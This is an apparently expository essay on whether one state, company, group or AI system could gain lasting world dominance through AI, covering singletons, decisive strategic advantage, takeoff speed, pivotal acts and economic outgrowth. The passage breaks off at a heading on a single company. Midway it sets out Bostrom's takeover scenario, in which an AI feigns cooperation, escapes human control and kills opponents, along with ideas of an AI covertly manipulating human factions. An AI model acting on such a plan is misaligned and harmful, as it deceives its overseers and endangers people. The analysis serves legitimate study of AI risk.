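# Could one actor gain lasting world dominance through AI? Digital routes, physical routes and their combination

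## What a singleton is and what becoming one requires

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that such an agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It could also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton can have no independent powers within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if self-governing space colonies were close enough to reach it.

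A world government is only one kind of singleton. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human), provided that nobody else could threaten the machine's existence or thwart its plans. Bostrom's oddest example is a moral code, with no ruler, that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people have adopted it and can check on one another well enough, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code spreads to everyone. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world. His examples can all solve global coordination problems, such as a ruinous arms race. A singleton could still contain many independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does.

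A singleton could form without conquest. Bostrom thinks that support for one could build gradually if coordination problems became more pressing, and that a catastrophe could speed this up. The League of Nations and the United Nations, the two most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government, both came out of world wars. He also warns that a bad singleton would harm a whole civilisation, because it would have no competitors or neighbours. Today, a state that ruins its economy may fall behind its competitors, lose people to emigration or learn from a neighbour that does better.

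Bostrom's *singleton hypothesis* is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he thinks this is more likely true than not. He points to a long trend towards larger units of organisation, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and regional alliances. He also expects some technologies, including AI, to make a singleton easier to form, though wider use of cryptography might make some kinds harder. These arguments are a weak basis for a probability, since the trend has never produced a single organisation at the top, and Bostrom calls the question open.

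The singleton hypothesis is also much broader than the worry that one actor could use AI to put itself beyond challenge without the agreement of the others. The hypothesis does not specify when or how a singleton would form, so it would come true if the world's states merged by treaty in a thousand years, or if everyone slowly converged on the same values. Someone can therefore consistently accept the hypothesis and deny that one actor could gain that position through AI.

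### Decisive strategic advantage

Such an actor would need what is usually called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a term Bostrom coined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Bostrom defines it as a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough for its holder to "achieve complete world domination".

Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces the idea behind the term to the statistician I. J. Good. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people would also be better at designing machines, so the cycle could continue until machines had left humans far behind. He called this an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a state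 that gained a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace what scholars of international relations call anarchy, the current absence of any authority above states, with hierarchy. If the superintelligence escaped human control, it might end up at the top itself.

Discussions of this topic often conflate four things: having the advantage, being willing to use it, completing the takeover, and keeping control afterwards. Bostrom's definition covers only the first. An actor could have the means to dominate the world and never use them, as the United States arguably did during its short atomic monopoly. In *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, KatjaGrace (2014) splits his argument into two questions: whether a project will gain the advantage, and whether it will then use it to form a singleton. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence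 would be more likely than a human group to use it this way. Even a willing actor might fail to complete the takeover, or complete it and later lose control.

Other writers count a strategic advantage as decisive only if it lasts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), for example, defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead that its holder can maintain indefinitely or even increase. A country that conquered everyone but lost control thirty years later would meet Bostrom's definition but not this one.

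Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, is stricter in another way, defining the advantage as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by opponents. Besides the singleton, he describes three other futures: a multipolar world in which politics or competition stops any one agent from becoming a singleton, an ecosystem of interdependent AI systems that nobody can switch off, and a world in which machine intelligence never reaches the human level.

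Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, proposes a test that is easier to apply. Under his definition, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can unilaterally stop all other actors from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues its own development, and if it plausibly has the political will to do so. Stopping rivals in this way resembles what the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called a "pivotal act", the use of an aligned AI to halt all competing AI projects. Pimpale deliberately departs from Bostrom by requiring political will, because he argues that a weapon its owner would never use, even in retaliation, can hardly count as decisive. A terrorist group might be willing to use a weapon that killed nearly all of humanity, whereas a democracy would not, so the same weapon could give only the terrorist group a decisive strategic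 advantage. An actor could also gain this advantage without a war. For example, an enforceable treaty that concentrated AI development in one international project and strongly punished defectors would, by Pimpale's definition, give it to the countries leading the project.

The test has two problems. First, political will can change faster than technology, so a coup could give a country a decisive strategic advantage overnight without adding anything to its arsenal. Second, a leader could freeze a rival's technology without ruling the rival. Pimpale connects freezing to ruling by arguing that a leader who keeps advancing while everyone else stands still will eventually dominate. That is plausible if the rival cannot retaliate, but a rival that already has a large nuclear arsenal does not need stronger technology to refuse to submit, which is why Pimpale adds a separate condition about retaliation.

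### Five requirements

An actor must do five things to become a lasting singleton through AI: gain a sufficient lead, turn that lead into power over others, protect itself from retaliation, finish before rivals respond, and maintain its control.

A *lead* is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present AI capability. A given lead matters more when AI is advancing faster. Systems six months apart are fairly similar when progress is slow, but might have little in common during an intelligence explosion. *Diffusion*, the spread of a technology to followers by trade, copying, leaks, theft or independent discovery, works against any lead. According to KatjaGrace's summary, the gap between leading projects and their followers ran from a few months to a few years in the historical cases that Bostrom reviews.

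It is harder to say how large a lead is enough. Takahashi argues that being slightly better at predicting opponents, or slightly quicker to react, does not secure dominance. Many problems become so much harder as they grow that extra computing power brings only logarithmic gains, so each further step of advantage requires a multiple of the computing power needed for the one before. To be sure of not being outwitted, an agent would need orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone else. He allows that chance might give one agent a temporary, nearly decisive edge, which the agent might make permanent before the others catch up.

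The actor must then turn its lead into power over other people, through digital means, physical means or both. *Digital means* are those that act through computers and communication, such as AI research, cyber attack, espionage, persuasion and surveillance. *Physical means* are those that act through matter and territory, such as factories, energy, robots, weapons, armed forces and space assets. The two differ in what an actor must already own. Pimpale points out that a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, while a cyberweapon requires only a computer.

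*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how a leader could convert its AI lead into a decisive economic, industrial and eventually military advantage while using its AI to interfere with its adversaries' AI development. The interference could be entirely digital, but the industrial build-up would have to be partly physical. Two terms describe how that build-up might outpace the followers. An *industrial explosion* is a period in which AI-run factories and robots build more factories and robots faster and faster. A *decisive economic advantage*, the subject of RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), is a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Sceptics reply, as Rendall and colleagues note, that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they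 change anything.

Mateusz doubts the conversion for a different reason. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but he judges that it still failed to impose the governments it wanted. His extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have only stone-age technology and have violently repelled attempts at contact. Despite a technological lead of thousands of years, no one has been able to impose their will there by morally acceptable means.

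The qualifier about moral cost matters a great deal. Any modern military could overrun North Sentinel in an afternoon, but none does because there is little to gain and the killing would be indefensible. The island is therefore evidence about willingness more than ability. The three wars are better evidence for Mateusz's point, since the United States was willing to fight them for years. Even so, they show the limits of ordinary military superiority, and advocates of racing for AI have much greater superiority in mind.

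Protection from retaliation mainly means protection from nuclear retaliation. A *second strike* is a nuclear-armed state's ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) explains that mutual assured destruction rests on this ability. If each side's weapons can survive the other's first strike, the near-certainty of devastating retaliation deters both from launching a large-scale attack. For this deterrence to work, the victim's leaders must be able and willing to order a response, enough weapons must survive to carry it out, and the damage must be of a kind the attacker cares about. A would-be singleton has to undermine at least one of these conditions.

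It also has to do so for every nuclear-armed rival. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale therefore requires the actor to disable all other states' arsenals simultaneously without suffering unacceptable damage. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* sets a harder test, in which the actor must overcome the most potent deterrents that rivals *could* build, rather than the ones they have now.

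All of this takes time, which rivals can use. The *transition period*, which some authors call breakout time, runs from a sufficient AI lead to the *point of no return*, after which no rival or group of rivals can undo the leader's dominance. Rivals first have to notice the bid and prepare a response, and the time they have left is the *response window*. If a transition took three years, and rivals spent one year noticing and another preparing, their response window would be one year. Rivals might also act before the transition begins. Pimpale cites *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for the argument that states which believe in decisive strategic advantage have a strong incentive to attack the leading country's AI projects pre-emptively, by cyber or physical means.

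Finally, the control has to last, perhaps with the help of surveillance. Bostrom's definition includes the power to prevent internal threats as well as external ones, so a conqueror has not established a singleton if a palace coup overthrows them and leaves the world divided again.

### Who might try

A state already has territory, armed forces and legal power over what happens there. It can also make open threats. Pimpale separates public capabilities, which an actor can reveal and still use, from covert ones, which rivals could neutralise if they knew about them. Usually only states can hold public capabilities, and a state that has one may get its way without using it. A bloc of states has more resources than a single state but must first agree on who decides.

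A company starts with AI models and computing power, but it operates on a state's territory. According to KatjaGrace's summary, Bostrom expects that a government that saw an intelligence explosion coming might monitor the projects involved or take control of them. This gives a company with ambitions of its own a reason for secrecy. In Pimpale's example, an AI lab's drone swarm is valuable only while the state does not know about it. He thinks covert capabilities tend to cause more harm, because their owner cannot make anyone back down with a threat nobody knows about and has to carry it out.

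A small group with almost no resources of its own may still have access to those of a state or a company. KatjaGrace's summary distinguishes the people who work on a project from the people who control it, and the controlling group can be much smaller. How long its access lasts then matters. Pimpale asks whether a rogue employee with a few hours' control of an advanced AI, or a military coup with a few days' control, could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Neither could use a route that requires years of construction unless it kept control of what it had seized.

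The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's post, doubted that small groups could get far. New technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition, before a few people can exploit them alone. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A commenter objected that the team would only have to match a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. His estimate depends heavily on the starting budget. A project with a hundred billion dollars would need roughly a 100-fold increase, and so would a small group that captured such a project.

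An AI system acting for itself can use only the computers it runs on, the networks they connect to, and the people it can persuade or pay. It would have to get physical means through others, at least at first. It might also not be a single actor in any useful sense. KatjaGrace points out that all the copies of one AI program could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still hold no decisive strategic advantage, because different parties across society might control different copies.

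## The view that a fast lead in AI is enough

On this view, an actor with a large enough lead in AI could acquire everything else it needed. A project whose AI can improve AI widens its lead over its rivals. It eventually has a system good enough at strategy, research, hacking and persuasion to get the money, factories and weapons the project lacked at the start. Bostrom set out the case in *Superintelligence*, building on ideas that Yudkowsky had promoted since 2001 and had defended in a book-length debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which the two later published.

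### How the leader pulls away

Bostrom's argument starts from a ratio. How fast a system improves depends on the *optimization power* applied to it, roughly the amount of skilled design effort, and on its *recalcitrance*, how strongly it resists further improvement:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

At first, people supply nearly all of the effort to improve the AI. *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary from the same reading group as KatjaGrace's post, explains why Bostrom expects this effort to grow. AI that reaches human level attracts investment, and a project can expand greatly just by buying more hardware. After the *crossover*, much of the effort comes from the AI itself, and the cycle of self-improvement that Good described begins. Bostrom thinks the growth in effort alone could produce a rapid takeoff, and he also expects recalcitrance, the difficulty of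 improving the AI, to fall.

If effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows only at a steady rate. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that Bostrom's arguments for a fast takeoff are circular, because his scenarios are plausible only if some key part of the takeoff is already fast. The argument that a feedback loop exists isn't circular, but it doesn't establish how fast the loop will run.

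A loop also doesn't guarantee a single winner. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives the usual argument that it would. Once AI systems do all the research, whoever has the best systems improves fastest, so any gap between leader and follower can only widen. But KatjaGrace points out that until a project reaches the crossover, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. The leader might therefore reach the crossover with several rivals close behind.

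In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) restates Bostrom's reasons for thinking the leader could still stay ahead. The parts of an AI system can share one goal, so it avoids the disloyalty and slow communication that hamper large human organisations. Even a rival that discovered the leader's method would need time to switch to it. Wu replies that rivals can make progress by their own methods, and that they have time to catch up if the leader runs into diminishing returns. The point about loyalty is also weaker while people still run the project, because they can leak its secrets however loyal the software is.

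### Why the speed of takeoff matters

Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. If capability doubles every *T* months and the leader is *L* months ahead, the leader's capability is 2^(*L*/*T*) times the follower's, so a lead of the same length gives a larger advantage in a faster takeoff.

The advantage from a six-month lead depends on how fast AI capability grows. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is half a doubling ahead, which makes it about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every two weeks, the leader is about thirteen doublings ahead, or about 8,000 times as capable, and the follower may have no way of resisting it.

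The calculation assumes that the fast pace lasts all six months and that the follower stays six months behind, but neither is certain. If a two-week doubling time lasted only a month, the leader would gain two extra doublings. A follower that stole the leader's model could erase the gap almost immediately.

In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast change would probably give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might suddenly hold 90% of what mattered if the ability to do AI research became far more valuable than everything else. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

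Others think a slower takeoff could be enough. According to 2020 notes on *Superintelligence* from a readers' blog, Bostrom thought the leading project might gain the advantage even if the takeoff wasn't fast. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, defended a similar claim by analogy with historical cases. He used "soft takeoff" to mean something like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. His later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* restates the original argument in an improved form, explains an important flaw in one of its key arguments and updates his overall view. The claim remains open, but the argument for the fast version is more straightforward.

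The kind of AI that companies build has made the fastest takeoff scenarios less likely. Pimpale notes that Yudkowsky thought a takeoff might take days or even hours, and that he and others at first expected advanced AI to be explicitly programmed. Such a program could rewrite itself quickly. Today's large language models need long training runs, so Pimpale expects them to take months or years to go from human level to strong superintelligence. Several projects might then take off at once, with none far ahead.

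Measured AI progress is also much slower than a doubling every two weeks. The research organisation METR tracks how long the tasks that AI systems can complete would take skilled people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites METR's earlier finding that this length doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, but a later correction lowered the values for recent models. A six-month lead amounts to less than one doubling at the older rate and about two doublings, or a fourfold advantage, at the newer rate.

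The speed-up fits the fast-lead view, but it isn't evidence of a self-sustaining loop, because task length doesn't measure research speed. A model might finish a day's programming while people still choose the experiments and training runs still take weeks. People who believe in a fast takeoff can fairly reply that they expect a sharp break only after the crossover, so a moderate trend beforehand doesn't refute their view, though it can't support it much either.

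According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, the AI company Anthropic claimed in a pitch deck that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". In October 2026 several companies were still competing for first place. The later cycles have barely begun, so the prediction could still come true.

### From better AI to power over the world

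If one project does get far ahead, its system still has to turn intelligence into power. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's summary of Bostrom's next stage, lists the six abilities that would matter most: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Bostrom calls an ability a *superpower* only if the system is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined, so being a better hacker than any individual human wouldn't be enough.

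The system wouldn't need all six at the start. One that was excellent at AI research and hopeless with people could use the first skill to give itself the second. Bostrom's takeover scenario relies on this, and it has four phases:

1. **Before criticality.** Researchers build a *seed AI*, an early system that becomes increasingly useful in improving itself. It runs in their data centre, on their electricity.
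2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The AI becomes the main force behind its own progress and sets off an intelligence explosion. It might gain whichever superpowers it still lacks.
3. **Covert preparation.** It works out a robust long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative and, if necessary, escapes from human control.
4. **Overt implementation.** It carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

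The scenario starts in software but depends on physical means throughout. The first two phases require chips and power. In Bostrom's list, hacking is partly a way to steal hardware and infrastructure, and technology research is a way to create military force. An AI with only an internet connection would need people to build its first equipment, whether or not they knew what it was for. The covert phase is therefore the hardest to carry out as described, because the AI has to prepare enough physical force to win without anyone noticing, and factories are much harder to hide than plans.

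Purely digital power can be fragile. Wealth recorded on other people's computers, for example, lasts only as long as those people honour the records. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant worried about an AI so good at trading that it gained a large share of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would shut down electronic trading and make people buy shares in person, on paper. A third was more worried by an AI that ran a shipping conglomerate, because it would know how to deal with the physical world.

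An AI might avoid this problem by using humans' physical power. In a comment on KatjaGrace's post, Kokotajlo suggested that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one side or covertly manipulating events. He was defending a comparison with the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred Spaniards relied heavily on local allies. Another commenter had objected that European diseases contributed much to the Spanish victories. The conquests show that a small force can win by using divisions among its opponents, but they provide little evidence about what it could achieve through intelligence alone.

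The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that intelligence brings power so reliably. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replies, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Perhaps a superintelligence would be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no dominance over us. One explanation in the discussion is that humans became powerful by passing knowledge on and adding to it over generations. That weakens the argument from brain size but gives little reassurance about AI, since AI systems can copy and share what they learn far more easily than people can.

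### The pivotal act

A project with a short lead has a reason to use it quickly. If a careful project is six months ahead of a reckless one, its precautions won't protect anyone if the reckless project builds a dangerous superintelligence half a year later. Yudkowsky's answer was the pivotal act, in which the leader uses an AI that reliably does what its makers intend to stop every competing project before it gets that far. Pimpale describes the aim as locking in a good future.

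In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, Sebastian_Hagen imagined an AI that left society alone except to block catastrophes, and dealt with dangerous projects by interfering with their hardware. A single intervention is unlikely to be enough, because engineers who lose a data centre still know how to build another. The leader would have to keep watching and intervening for as long as anyone could try again. An actor that can do this indefinitely is already close to being a singleton, whatever it intended at the start.

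The temptation to act first has a precedent. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a commentary on a 2025 scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, compares the leader in AI to the United States in 1947, when it had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union did not. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union before the monopoly ended. The United States never did, and Pimpale recounts that President Eisenhower later recoiled at how many people a preventive war would kill. The commentary suggests that the owner of a superintelligence could use it to change a regime without bloodshed, which might remove that restraint.

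### Situational Awareness and the policies that followed

The same reasoning reached a much wider audience through *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the chapter *the free world must prevail*, he imagines billions of automated scientists making a century of military progress in less than a decade. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War, where he credits the American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years that let it defeat the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

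Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion were rapid. In the rapid case, the first superintelligences might win before anyone had deployed them widely, by using hacking to shut down rival militaries, along with limited drone swarms and new biological weapons. This is the closest he comes to describing a victory by software, and it still requires some physical weapons.

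The Gulf War supports only part of his argument. It shows what a technological lead can do on a battlefield once the equipment exists. The coalition had already developed, manufactured and fielded its better weapons over decades, whereas a new superintelligence would begin with designs. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and Saddam Hussein was still in power when the war ended.

Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States and its allies must stay ahead. He calls hopes for an early safety treaty fanciful, because each side would fear that the other was about to reach superintelligence first. He would prefer them to build a clear lead and then offer China and other adversaries a deal in which they accept limits on dangerous AI in exchange for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody will interfere in their affairs. A two-year lead would also leave time to slow down for safety,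 while a two-month lead would leave almost none. He adds that poor security at American laboratories could let China steal the whole lead.

Pimpale describes the essays as widely read in technology and government, and notes that Ivanka Trump publicly recommended them. President Trump's AI Action Plan later described a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The similar framing doesn't prove that the essays shaped the plan, and Pimpale observes that the government had not centralised AI development in the way Aschenbrenner predicted.

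Some people who take the intelligence explosion just as seriously oppose racing. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the 2025 scenario, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the proposal, says the plan depends on the United States and China regulating AI jointly. In the plan's story, the American government realises in the late 2020s that it has no control over events while the race continues. The plan's supporters hope that fear of losing, which Aschenbrenner thinks makes a treaty unworkable, will lead both countries to sign one.

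### Experiments and materials

Critics of the fast-lead view object that intelligence can't replace experiments, materials and construction. In Pimpale's summary of their case, a "wonderweapon" may need large amounts of power and slow physical tests, armed forces may struggle to integrate it, and it may fail when they first use it. Wu notes that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb exploded only in July 1945, and even then the United States did not gain control of the world. Wu adds that rivals have an easier task than the leader, because they only have to stop it from becoming dominant.

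Suppose a weapon takes ten years to develop: seven for thinking and design, and three for testing and construction. An AI that did all the thinking and design instantly would still need three years. If the leader were only six months ahead, its rivals would have similar AI long before the weapon was ready.

Defenders of this view reply that AI would shorten the physical work too, since better designs need fewer failed prototypes and many experiments can run at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of technological development into years or months. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a similar hope that AI might ease a shortage of computing power by designing better chips and speeding up their production. Aschenbrenner concedes that many frictions could slow progress, but he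 thinks a decisive military advantage would not require godlike advances.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects development to continue at its present pace. It applies less well to a leader that has only a few months to finish the remaining tests and construction before its rivals catch up. Such a leader would have to rely on what already exists, such as computers it could break into and people it could persuade.

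## The view that one country or bloc could outgrow the rest

A leader with years to spare, rather than months, could try to out-build everyone else as well as exploit what already exists. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the country leading in AI could end up producing more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He calls the essay speculative and tentative.

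Industrialisation is a partial precedent. The countries that industrialised pulled far ahead of the rest in what historians call the Great Divergence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a January 2026 White House paper by President Trump's economic advisers, asks whether AI could bring a second one. But several countries industrialised, and none outgrew all the others combined. Davidson therefore needs to explain why AI would put only one country or bloc far ahead.

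### Growth that speeds up

His reason is that growth could accelerate. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays the same, so if the American economy is eight times the size of the British one today, it will still be eight times the size in a century.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work people can do, might break this pattern if it came with robots for the manual work. A country could spend part of its output on chips and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy grew, which is called superexponential growth. Davidson's argument starts from this view, though he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

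He illustrates it with this curve:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time in years, and k sets how strongly size feeds growth. On this curve, the growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1:

| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Ratio |
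|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

Both countries follow the same growth rule throughout, and most of the gap between them opens in the last decade. The larger country passes 99% of their combined output about six months before year 50. At year 50 the formula gives it infinite output, so a real economy would have to stop following the formula before then, because of some physical or technological limit.

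As with AI capability, a lead of a given length produces a larger gap when growth is faster. In Davidson's example, two economies both grow at 3% a year and one is 50% larger, which puts it about 14 years ahead. If both later speed up until output doubles every two years, and the smaller one is still 14 years behind, the leader is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. Davidson thinks output could eventually double in weeks, which would require an industrial explosion far faster than anything in economic history.

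### Half the world's output

The curve leaves out trade between countries. Countries that trade with one another behave more like a single economy, so the largest trading bloc would outgrow the rest, even if the largest country were outside it. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, those producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

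He thinks the leader in AI could outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from about 1% to 8%. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce a little over 70% of world output. The same increase would give China two-thirds.

The British figures offer only weak support for this. Britain's rise took four centuries and stopped at 8%, far below the half that Davidson requires. The rest of the world also kept nearly all of its share, whereas an American rise on the same scale would cut everyone else from three-quarters of world output to just over a quarter.

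A bloc would need to grow less than a single country to produce more than half of world output. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5%, though without Australia their share would fall below half.

No country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips takes many steps in different countries and uses lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. A leader that stopped trading overnight would have to rediscover much of what its suppliers know. Davidson supposes that every country's output might then fall to a third of its former level. A leader that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and it would soon recover if its economy was doubling every year or faster. He thinks the leader would more plausibly withdraw gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get a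 deal that kept it on course to outgrow the others.

This works only if the losses fall evenly. Suppose the leader has 55% of world output and the others 45%. If the leader's output falls to a third of its earlier level and the others' falls only to a half, the leader is left with about 45% of the new total. By Davidson's argument, the others could then outgrow it. A country that is strong in AI but imports its chip-making machines could well lose more than its suppliers do.

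### Copying the leader

Davidson finds the diffusion of technology the most convincing objection. Followers can copy technology that the leader has to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the United States in the 20th century. AI has spread this way too. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that improved its answers by using more computing power as it worked, and one published graph made similar systems much easier to build. Followers can also buy access to a model and train their own on its outputs, or buy a robot and take it apart to see how it works.

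Ordinary business would spread technology even without spies. AI supplies mental work, which is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. American AI might therefore direct German workers in German factories to build robots, which would build more robots in Germany. If several American AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the profit. Such sales would make the United States richer but reduce its share of world output. A government that wanted to protect that share would have to forbid the sales, against the wishes of its companies and at the risk of losing the customers to China.

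Davidson therefore concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort. Shutting out fellow democracies would conflict with many Americans' values and make them poorer. He considers two other possibilities more realistic. A small group might seize power in the United States and use obedient AI to run the government and economy. Or the United States and its allies might extend their existing export controls on AI chips to leave authoritarian states behind. A bloc led by China could do the same if China were ahead.

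The United States has both promoted and restricted foreign access to its technology. The White House describes a strategy of gaining global dominance through technology exports. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government, citing national security, told Anthropic to suspend every foreign national's access to two of its most advanced models. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, including Americans.

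Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, sees such restrictions as a warning that countries without frontier AI (the most capable systems) could fall behind permanently. He writes that by late May 2026 a handful of American firms had a two-month head start in using the best model. In his view, developers and the American government have reason to favour domestic buyers because they fear misuse and copying of the models by foreigners, and may not have enough computing power to serve everyone. A two-month delay matters little while the models are mainly used to find security flaws, but he expects the effects to compound as models take on more research and production.

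The June order shows that a government can cut off foreign users almost at once. It is much weaker evidence that a government would keep them cut off for years to gain an economic advantage. The stated reason was security, and the order interrupted an American company's sales at home as well as abroad.

Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that diffusion might hardly matter, because people leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If the leader's AI is advancing technology 100 times faster than normal, a rival that needs a year to copy a product ends up with something long obsolete. The leader would also have fewer leaks, because AI systems would replace the employees who knew the secrets. On these assumptions, he thought even a small country with a six-month lead might outgrow the world, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

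Davidson answered that followers would have AI of their own, which should speed up copying as much as invention. The disagreement then depends on how far behind the followers' AI is. He accepted that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. But the software gains would eventually run out, and followers would then reach similar AI. If the industrial build-up still had years to go, they would have time to catch up. He also thought ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo expected the leader to buy, bribe or hack its way past both companies.

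### Breaking up the winners

A bloc that could outgrow the rest might still hesitate, because doing so would set a dangerous precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. If 51 of them join forces and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer that nobody started.

He gives four reasons why they might go ahead anyway. They might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology, such as liberal democracy, that no smaller faction could use to exclude the others. They might use AI to make promises they could not later break. Or the winner might be a single country whose government could stop any part from breaking away.

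Davidson finds shared ideology and government control the most convincing of these. But government control depends on who controls the government. One reader pointed out that if AI made a few people enormously rich and everyone else relatively poor, the population might become too weak to help the government resist the elite.

### Claiming the solar system

Even a huge economic lead might not last, because a leader that reached the limits of technology would stop growing, and followers could reach the same limits later. Davidson's second argument is that the leader could keep its lead by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so an economy that captured the rest could in principle grow about a billionfold, if it did not run short of materials.

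Suppose a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the solar system's resources. Its share would stay the same, but its temporary lead would become permanent. Other countries could no longer catch up just by copying its technology, because they would not have the energy and materials to use it on the same scale.

Space would help a country *become* dominant only if the race for its resources were winner-takes-all, so that a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of them. Davidson leaves open whether it would be. Rivals who expected this outcome would have a strong reason to interfere. He suggests that the leader might reassure them with a credible commitment to respect their sovereignty, but the leader would soon be too strong for anyone to enforce it.

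### A single company

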